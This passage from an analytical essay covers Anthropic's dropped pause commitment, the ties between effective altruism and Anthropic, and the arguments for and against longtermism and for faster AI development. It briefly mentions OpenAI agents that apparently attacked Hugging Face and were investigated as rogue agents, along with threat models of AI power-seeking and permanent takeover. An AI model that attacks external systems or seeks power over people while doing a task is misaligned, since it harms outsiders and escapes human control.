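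None of this is direct evidence that voters support longtermism. A voter who fears that AI will take her job is worried about the next few years, and even one who fears extinction may be thinking only of people now alive. To measure support for longtermism, a pollster would have to ask whether people would give up something they value today for distant generations, and no ballot in November included that question. Longtermists may still welcome the results, because politicians who fear angry voters could pass laws that also reduce extinction risk. But those voters might lose interest once electricity bills fell or the data centres moved elsewhere.

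### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known attempt by an AI company to bind itself in advance with if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

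On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without the promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished.
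- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Limits on what one company can do.** The strictest safeguards might be impossible without help. A RAND report had said that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also feared falling behind less careful rivals. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy keeps the company's existing safeguards but presents many of the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also adds public, non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models.

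The old promise had been weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They argue that a company that is unlikely to pause should say so, because otherwise it has an incentive to deny that its models have reached a dangerous threshold.

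They also describe the drawbacks of the change. A company that broke a public promise would have faced scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas one that publishes a worrying risk report and carries on will attract much less attention. A pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Other companies may now weaken their own promises without adding any new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. It must get independent review only in narrow circumstances.

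Anthropic's argument about competition is sound but limited, because the company already had competitors in 2023. By the time of its decision, it had also learned that governments would not step in as it had hoped, and a pause had become far more expensive. It completed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion in mid-February, and less than two weeks later it invited current and former staff to sell up to $6 billion of shares. There is no evidence that these deals caused the decision, and Anthropic's stated reasons are enough to explain it. Still, a voluntary promise gives little protection if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes more expensive. Anthropic revised the policy another three times by the end of May.

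Williams and Freund add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It later did so. In October Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants much stronger precautions, examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic and Leading the Future were therefore both prepared to accept pre-emption of state law, but they disagreed over how strict the national rule should be.

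### Does Anthropic's wealth compromise effective altruists?

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would be worth $112 billion at that price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Coefficient Giving and its predecessors had given away about $7 billion in total. Many employees also plan to donate, although most cannot sell the bulk of their shares until spring.

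Critics fear that this money will make effective altruists protect Anthropic. Many charities that study or criticise AI companies hope to receive some of it, and the donations will be larger if Anthropic's share price is high. A law that slowed AI development would probably lower the price. The charities therefore have a reason to be lenient with Anthropic and to prefer policies it would accept, even if nobody asks them to. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes the result as an AI company's staff becoming the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it.

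Anthropic has extensive personal ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on its new scaling policy. Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic later that year and explains why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival developers combined.

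There is much less evidence that these ties have changed anyone's decisions. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder can reject a group for many reasons, and her group stood to gain from the funding. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies and to its openness to handing the future to AI. The second objection is about values and would remain even if everyone sold their shares. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, similarly dislikes the people who are becoming rich.

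Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, relies heavily on the example of Sam Bankman-Fried. The comparison with FTX is poor in one important way, because Bankman-Fried's donations came from a fraud and charities later had to return some of them, whereas Anthropic sells a real product. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, future donations would shrink, but nobody would have grounds to reclaim earlier ones.

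A $36 million grant from Coefficient had helped to pay for the work of Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped to investigate OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if such groups come to depend on fortunes made from AI, a fall in AI shares would cut funding for scrutiny just as the need for it was growing.

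Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered the charge of bias by saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune. METR goes further and refuses donations from AI companies and their executives.

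The best reply is that effective altruists were paying for work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, when the subject seemed eccentric and nobody could have expected to profit from it. Their belief in that risk therefore cannot have come from owning Anthropic shares. Many shareholders have also promised to give away most of their wealth, so simple greed is a weak explanation for what they say.

This reply is a good defense of the belief that AI is dangerous, but a weaker one of the belief that Anthropic should keep building, which became more valuable to the movement as the company grew. Promising to donate doesn't remove the financial incentive to hold that second belief. A person who wants to pay for malaria treatment or safety research still has a reason to want a higher share price, and may find it easier to act on that reason because the money is for others. Karnofsky has acknowledged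 part of the problem, noting that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to non-profits that might review its safety claims.

One test of whether the safety movement has been bought is whether safety groups criticise Anthropic when it would hurt. The Hugging Face investigation is not evidence either way, because OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. But the Center for AI Safety published its statement against Anthropic the day before the shares began trading, and Coefficient's predecessor gave millions to Yudkowsky's institute, which wants AI development to stop. By November 2026 the movement had clearly not been bought, though most of the money had not yet arrived.

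### How well does money predict a position?

Financial interest predicts some positions well. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies and gave $50 million to a campaign for light regulation. Brockman helps run OpenAI and supported the same campaign. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when pausing had become very expensive.

Financial interest does not always predict which side someone takes. Jacob Coxon gave up his stock options when he left Anthropic. Chris Larsen made billions in cryptocurrency but funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused mainly on regulating AI, which spent $977,000 helping Rutinel win his primary in Colorado. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, planned to invest up to $145 billion in 2026, yet he is the main funder of people who want AI companies to be more careful.

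Anthropic and OpenAI are the hardest pair to explain, because they sell similar products to similar customers, yet Anthropic and its chief executive supported one network while OpenAI's president supported the other. Financial motives do not predict which side each would take, since they could explain the opposite choices equally well. As it is, strict rules might favour a company known for caution, and loose ones might help a company trying to catch up.

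A company's interests are a better guide to which burdens it will accept. In its new policy, Anthropic promises stronger safeguards if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to match a rival's better protections, but only where the cost is similar. Anthropic has also paid for a campaign to regulate its whole industry. It has been much more willing to support burdens that its competitors would have to share than to accept a pause alone.

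## What is the case for putting the distant future first?

An argument can be sound or unsound regardless of who funds it. The case for putting the distant future first consists of a few premises and a good deal of arithmetic, and critics have found weak points in both.

### The argument, premise by premise

In outline, Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism as follows:

1. The expected number of future people is vast.
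2. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and people should compare options by expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability.
3. Some things people can do now would predictably improve the far future.
4. Per dollar, the expected benefit of doing those things is many times larger than the best that money can achieve in the near term.
5. Therefore the options that do the most good overall are the ones that do the most for the far future.
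6. When a great deal is at stake, and the best options break no serious moral rule and require only comparatively minor sacrifices, people ought to choose one of them.
7. The most important choices people face today are of this kind.
8. Therefore people ought to choose what is best, or nearly best, for the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill think the argument still holds under several changes to the second premise, such as allowing for risk aversion. It would fail if welfare were discounted even modestly merely because it lies in the future.

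The first premise does not require confidence that humanity will last. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, even a 0.1 percent chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, gives an expected 100 trillion future lives. Space settlement or conscious machines would raise that number much higher. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives (a 1 followed by 32 zeros) to the expected total, so the largest scenario anyone takes seriously dominates that total. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, but they repeat the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), the figure for a future confined to Earth.

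The predictable effects of most actions shrink over time, so the third premise depends on finding conditions that would last for a very long time once they began. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is a world ruled permanently by a superintelligence, or by a dictator who used one to crush all opposition and later handed power to it.

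Greaves and MacAskill compare three ways of spending $100 with spending it on bednets, which saves 0.025 lives in the near term. The table shows the expected number of lives saved or added under different assumptions about how many people will live in the future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
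| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bednets in every column, but it has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have tracked asteroids for decades and can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of those catastrophes. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. They wrote when Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk. Its successor now spends far more, so another $100 probably buys less safety, but the margins in the first two columns are large enough that AI safety would still beat bednets there.

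The case for putting the distant future first is stronger for AI because AI could lead to a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction. Many people think that nobody is harmed if a happy person is never born, so they see extinction as bad mainly because of the deaths it involves. A permanent dictatorship could leave trillions of people living badly, which is a loss on almost any view.

### Safety before speed

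*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a paper Musk greatly admired, begins by estimating how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The size of that loss might seem to be a reason to hurry. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

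Bostrom then rejects the conclusion that technology should advance as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically hasten or delay technology only by years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, each percentage point of existential risk amounts to an expected loss of ten million years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk by one point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in 100 million.

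This comparison supports a pause only if waiting makes the world safer. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, it would raise the risk, and the same arithmetic would be an equally strong reason not to pause.

The result also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares about people who exist or will exist, but who sees no loss in happy people never being born. For her, extinction would be bad because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion or so people alive when he wrote. Bostrom puts that harm in the same range as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. If advanced technology might also let some living people survive for an extremely long time, she has a reason to want it soon, because they could die of old age before it arrived. In Bostrom's view, she therefore has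 to balance safety against speed, while someone who wants the greatest total welfare should always choose safety.

### What if the danger never ends?

Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity gets through the present danger, it will probably last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Many longtermists think the danger is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that if the danger stays that high, preventing a catastrophe this century achieves much less than it seems to, because a later one will probably destroy humanity anyway.

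His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this century and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of each century's value multiplied by the chance of surviving it, which comes to v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and if the risk is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999 times as much.

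Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent. The chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Surviving is worth 5v (v for this century and 4v for everything after it), so the cut adds two percent of 5v, or 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f times v, whatever the initial risk. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more catastrophes, but each one prevented saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out.

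A tenth of a century's value is a great deal of good, perhaps a billion lives, but far too little to support strong longtermism. If a century contains ten billion lives and survival is worth five centuries, then on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what money can do, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.05 lives rather than a trillion. That is only twice as many as $100 spent on bednets saves, and a fifth of those lives are in the present century.

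The answer changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is still 20 percent this century but falls to 0.1 percent in every later century, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. The same two-point improvement then adds 20v, 200 times as much as before. The $100 would save ten lives, 400 times the figure for bednets.

The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 16v. The gain falls to 2.8v if the period lasts ten centuries, and is back to 0.1v if it lasts 50. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first faces it for a weekend and should do almost anything to survive, because a long life may follow. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

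Other changes to the model help less. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, the gain at a constant 20 percent risk is only 4.5v. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every century adds only five-ninths of v. A longtermist who believes that the risk is high now therefore needs a reason to expect that it will soon become very low.

### Reasons to expect safety later

The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous stage a "time of perils", and he and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to leave it. Thorstad complains that they give few details. More powerful future technology could just as easily raise the risk. He estimates that even if all countries acted as one, those with at least 5 percent of the world's population would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe than they do now, far less than the argument requires.

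Settling space, which Musk favours for this reason, would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his estimate of total risk. A Mars colony would do little to stop a superintelligence that had already taken control of Earth. Some economic models predict that richer societies will eventually spend enough on safety to protect themselves, though in these models the danger comes mostly from consumption, not new technology.

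Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing every other threat. This is a serious gap because AI is the risk that most concerns longtermists. But an AI powerful enough to keep humanity safe forever could also be the permanent ruler that Greaves and MacAskill fear.

Longtermists can reply that they don't need to be sure the danger will end. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. In Thorstad's model, even a small chance of a safe future makes reducing risk much more valuable. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the safe future described above and a 90 percent chance to constant danger should value the same cut in risk at about 2.1v, or 21 times the constant-danger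 figure. The model shows that a high risk does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable, but it does not show that the future will be short.

Thorstad has also challenged the claim that AI is this dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but denies that anyone has shown that an AI would permanently disempower humanity to get that power. If he is right, the most important row of Greaves and MacAskill's table has much weaker support. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That answer is a poor guide to what an AI will do when it has a task to finish, as newer OpenAI agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

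### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

One objection to putting the distant future first is that a donor who wants to help people thousands of years from now may have no idea whether she will. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines this objection with two models in which it is harder to make a predictable difference further into the future. In one, humanity settles other star systems and the value of its future grows with the cube of time. In the other, people stay on Earth and growth stops.

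Tarsney found that the case for longtermism looked robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world, most of the expected benefit came from minuscule probabilities of astronomical success. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that he deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, for instance about the speed of interstellar travel and the number of future lives. His results are therefore more encouraging for longtermists than they first appear, provided longtermists are willing to act on very small chances.

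A harder problem is that people may not know whether their efforts help or harm. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because nobody had yet seen how much science could achieve. They reply that acting on the best available estimate is not irrational just because people are unaware of some considerations. They also say it would be too pessimistic to think that research meant to make AI safer is just as likely to make it less safe.

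That is reasonable to say about a technical experiment, but less so about a grant or a new company. Musk and Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI because they were worried about AI, and OpenAI then started the commercial race that many of its early supporters now fear. Greaves and MacAskill list this kind of uncertainty among the weakest points in their case.

Peter Singer draws a more modest conclusion, according to Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to help at a turning point in history, and would be worth doing even if we aren't at one. He gives no calculation for the first claim, and it would be a coincidence if the best way to help the poor were also the best way to prevent an engineered plague.

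### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They concede that refusing the gamble seems at least permissible, and they regard this kind of objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

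Refusing such gambles also has a drawback, however. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas describe a long series of bets, each offering a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Each step looks like an improvement, but the series leads from a certain benefit to an almost hopeless gamble. Anyone who rejects the last bet has to accept that, at some point in the series, a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.

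Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities aren't so small when a whole society acts. On their estimates, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of death that people wear seat belts to guard against on a 500-mile drive. But a donor who gives $10,000 towards that billion adds only a one-in-ten-billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the objection is harder to answer for individuals. It is therefore a stronger objection to telling a donor to give up bednets than to a national research programme.

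### What people owe to those already alive

Suppose an official has $1 billion and can either treat patients whose names she knows or lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. She might agree that the second option does more expected good and still believe she owes the money to the patients.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that people ought simply to do what is best when enough is at stake, which would require the official to put the distant future ahead of the patients. He also points out that large policies change who is born. If the official treats the patients, most of the people who later live in a worse world would not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that she has wronged any of them. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism also conflicts with moral views that do not allow adding up small benefits across many people, and that longtermists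 should try to refute these views instead of accommodating them.

In reply, Greaves and MacAskill point to duties that most people already accept. Voting or fighting in a just war can be a duty, even though one person's doing so gives any particular stranger only a tiny expected benefit. Climate policy also changes who will be born, yet few people conclude that governments may ignore the climate. These are good answers to anyone who denies all duties to future people. But Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which the official would have to do.

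They also set limits on what longtermism can demand. They doubt that it could justify atrocities and suggest that there may be a cap on how much sacrifice morality can require, although they think rich societies are nowhere near it. If the official is right to treat her patients, that limits what longtermists can require of her, but it does not refute the claim that the other option would have done more good.

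### Does the view serve the wealthy?

Crary thinks longtermism has succeeded because it suits the existing economic system, rather than because of the quality of its moral reasoning. She says it lets rich donors see themselves as saviours of humanity without asking where their wealth came from, and that tax exemptions let them direct money that voters could otherwise have controlled. As evidence, she notes that MacAskill and Ord mostly discuss climate remedies that leave the economy as it is, such as clean energy and international agreements. MacAskill does say that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but she calls this empty rhetoric because his practical advice is to donate to effective charities.

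This may well explain why donors liked longtermism, but it isn't a reason to think any of the premises are false. The charge also fits AI less well than climate, since a law that slowed AI would cost many of these donors money.

Crary also objects to the method itself. She argues that nobody can recognise an injustice by adding up welfare from a detached point of view, because injustice depends on history and on how one group has treated another. She therefore thinks the calculations are meaningless, and that dropping the emphasis on extinction would not improve them. Some effective altruists answer that they could also evaluate movements for social change, using qualitative measures from fields such as sociology and political theory. Crary's objection is strong against treating such calculations as the whole of morality, but weaker against the narrower belief that human extinction would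 be a terrible loss, which a person can hold without doing any calculations.

### A case that needs only living citizens

Every objection so far concerns people who don't yet exist. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety.

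Ord estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10 percent risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from an engineered pandemic and a 5 percent risk of a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply at least a 17 percent risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so on these estimates the average American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one within the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

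Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The precautions include better protective equipment, vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. If these lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per death prevented, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit would be $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for a decade reduces it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

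The weakest step is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, but they don't derive the figure. Under their cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley's case is much firmer for pandemics, which account for most of the programme's spending. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth up to $32 billion a year. That argument does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the programme, and Shulman and Thornley do not calculate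 whether slowing AI development would pass the same cost-benefit test.

### What longtermism can still add

Shulman and Thornley think longtermism's implications are too extreme for it to guide a democratic government. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for even a tiny reduction in that risk. It should also build underground colonies whose residents would spend their lives cut off from everyone else. Voters would remove any government that tried such policies.

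They also expect that spending beyond the ordinary cost-benefit test would achieve comparatively little. Suppose safer laboratories would halve the chance of an engineered outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe. If the risk starts at 1 percent, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the second removes only another quarter of a point. This is a sound reason to expect diminishing returns, but the numbers are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly returns diminish in practice.

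Some precautions would do little for anyone now alive. The main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a global disaster and then rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists should persuade people to value such precautions, and that governments should then count what citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually. There is some evidence that people are open to persuasion. In one survey, 23 percent of respondents thought human extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped people out, and the figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. However, people can agree in a survey without paying anything, and the $5 figure is only illustrative.

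Longtermism adds more to the debate over AI if a catastrophe is unlikely. Hubinger estimates a chance of more than 10 percent that AI kills everyone within a decade. A voter who accepted that estimate would have reason to support very expensive precautions for her own sake and her children's. If the chance were one in 100,000, she might reasonably prefer new medicines to a long delay, and only the value of future generations could give her a strong reason to wait.

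## What is the case for building faster?

One argument for building faster is that a long delay would hold back new medicines. Four others concern economic growth, the faults of early regulation, competition with China, and doubts about the danger itself. Someone can reject any one of these arguments and still accept the rest.

### Delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, promised an AI assistant to every scientist and doctor and predicted that new medicines would follow. His manifesto, published four months later, argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. In his view, AI matters most because it would supply the intelligence that produces every other technology. He thinks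 medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he compares slowing AI to murder because he believes AI could prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

He gives no numbers, but they could be large. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. Most of those people are alive today, so the argument doesn't depend on a theory about future generations. Regulators are also likely to undercount such deaths because, unlike patients killed by a drug, patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier can't be identified.

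Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. He blames its failure to spread on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country never built them. Per unit of electricity, coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents, so caution about reactors probably led to more deaths.

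But slowing the development of new models is different from slowing medicine. If companies stopped training larger models tomorrow, hospitals could keep using the existing ones and spend the time learning to use them well. Amodei's September proposal would limit how fast models improve, without withdrawing any. In the first essay, Andreessen himself lists health care, housing and education among the sectors that most resist new technology, and he blames government for it. If he is right, patients are waiting for hospitals and regulators more than for the next model. A new drug also needs years of human trials, whichever model helped design it.

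The manifesto condemns "any deceleration", which is too strong. A hospital that holds back a diagnostic tool for a month to check whether it misses tumours is slowing AI down and may save lives by doing so.

Still, a slowdown would delay any treatments that depend on models nobody has trained yet, such as a model that predicts side effects well enough to shorten trials. How much that delay matters depends on how far medical practice lags behind the best models. If hospitals are several generations behind, a year's pause would mostly let them catch up, but Andreessen's argument is much stronger if researchers are already finding cures with the newest models as soon as they appear.

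### Growth compounds

Tyler Cowen's argument for growth gives far more weight to future people than Andreessen's argument about medicine does. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen summarises his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. Most policies help some people and hurt others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. But Cowen thinks it is easy to judge a much richer society better, because almost everyone in it is better off, as in Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930. He adds that people's welfare matters just as much if they live later. Since growth compounds, a slightly higher rate eventually produces a much richer society, so he argues that people should maximise sustainable growth within the limits set by human rights. He counts leisure and a healthy environment as wealth, along with output.

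An income that grows at an annual rate g for t years is multiplied by (1 + g)^t. The table starts from an income of $80,000 per person, roughly the American figure in 2023, when Cowen did a similar calculation.

| Annual growth | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $215,000 | $580,000 |
| 2.5% | $275,000 | $945,000 |
| 3% | $351,000 | $1,537,000 |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes people more than two and a half times as rich after a century as they would otherwise have been. Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

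The middle row of the table is a better guide to what AI might do than the bottom one. Cowen guessed in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point a year to growth. In a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still expected growth to rise only from about 2 to 2.5 percent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a wider range. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), it estimates that AI could add as little as 0.2 points a year to labour productivity growth if companies adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if they adopt it fast and its abilities expand.

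In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Rob Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, asked Cowen why we should try to raise the growth rate rather than make sure that it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that he wanted *sustainable* growth, and that growth and stability usually go together. A stagnant country may be conquered, or may be unable to pay for defences against an asteroid. He had cut a good deal about existential risk from earlier drafts of his book because other books covered it, and he endorsed most of what effective altruists had written about it.

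This answer works for most economic policy but less well for a technology that might end growth. Cowen seemed to recognise the difficulty when Wiblin asked about redesigning human personalities through genetic engineering. He said that if civilisation is on an acceptable course and an event "possibly more important than nuclear weapons" is coming, people should probably be more worried than pleased. This reasoning applies at least as well to AI.

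Another reply is that the table compares growth rates that differ for a whole century, while a pause would only postpone the higher rate. If AI raised growth from 2 to 2.5 percent but a pause delayed that by ten years, income after a century would be about $900,000 instead of $945,000. A one-year pause would make income about half a percent lower in every later year. Across a whole economy that is a great deal of money, but far less than the loss from never having AI, which would leave income at $580,000.

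Cowen expects a shorter future than longtermists do, which gives him good reason to put more weight on growth. He told Wiblin that his most likely scenario was about ten billion people living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If humanity has only 1,000 years left, Bostrom's method implies that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten years, rather than ten million. Cowen also acknowledges that progress may be temporary, in which case neither faster growth nor anything else would bring lasting benefits.

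Critics also question whether people owe the future this much. In his Overcoming Bias review, *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that most people's actions suggest they don't care much about the distant future. The sociologist Joshua Kim, replying to Cowen's essay, asked why he should help make his grandchildren even richer when they will be much richer than he is anyway. He would give up some growth to spread today's wealth more evenly.

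For AI policy, the most important question is whether a slowdown would end. On Cowen's figures, a short pause would do little harm, but one that turned into decades of prohibition would move people from the middle row of the table to the top one. The slowdown of nuclear power in the United States is a worrying precedent because it lasted for decades.

### Early rules miss the danger and protect big companies

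In 1920s America, Baptists supported prohibition because they believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because prohibition removed their legal competitors. Economists use the story to explain how a sincere campaign for regulation can enrich people who don't care about its cause. In his first essay, Andreessen compares people who fear extinction to the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers. He expects the companies to write the rules and become a cartel. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", and observes that those banks later became much larger.

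Small companies are central to this argument because compliance costs much the same whatever a company's size. A $10 million licence would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but a start-up may have to close. Andreessen wants start-ups to compete without government help or obstruction, and he wants no barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He argues that start-ups force large companies to do better even when the start-ups fail.

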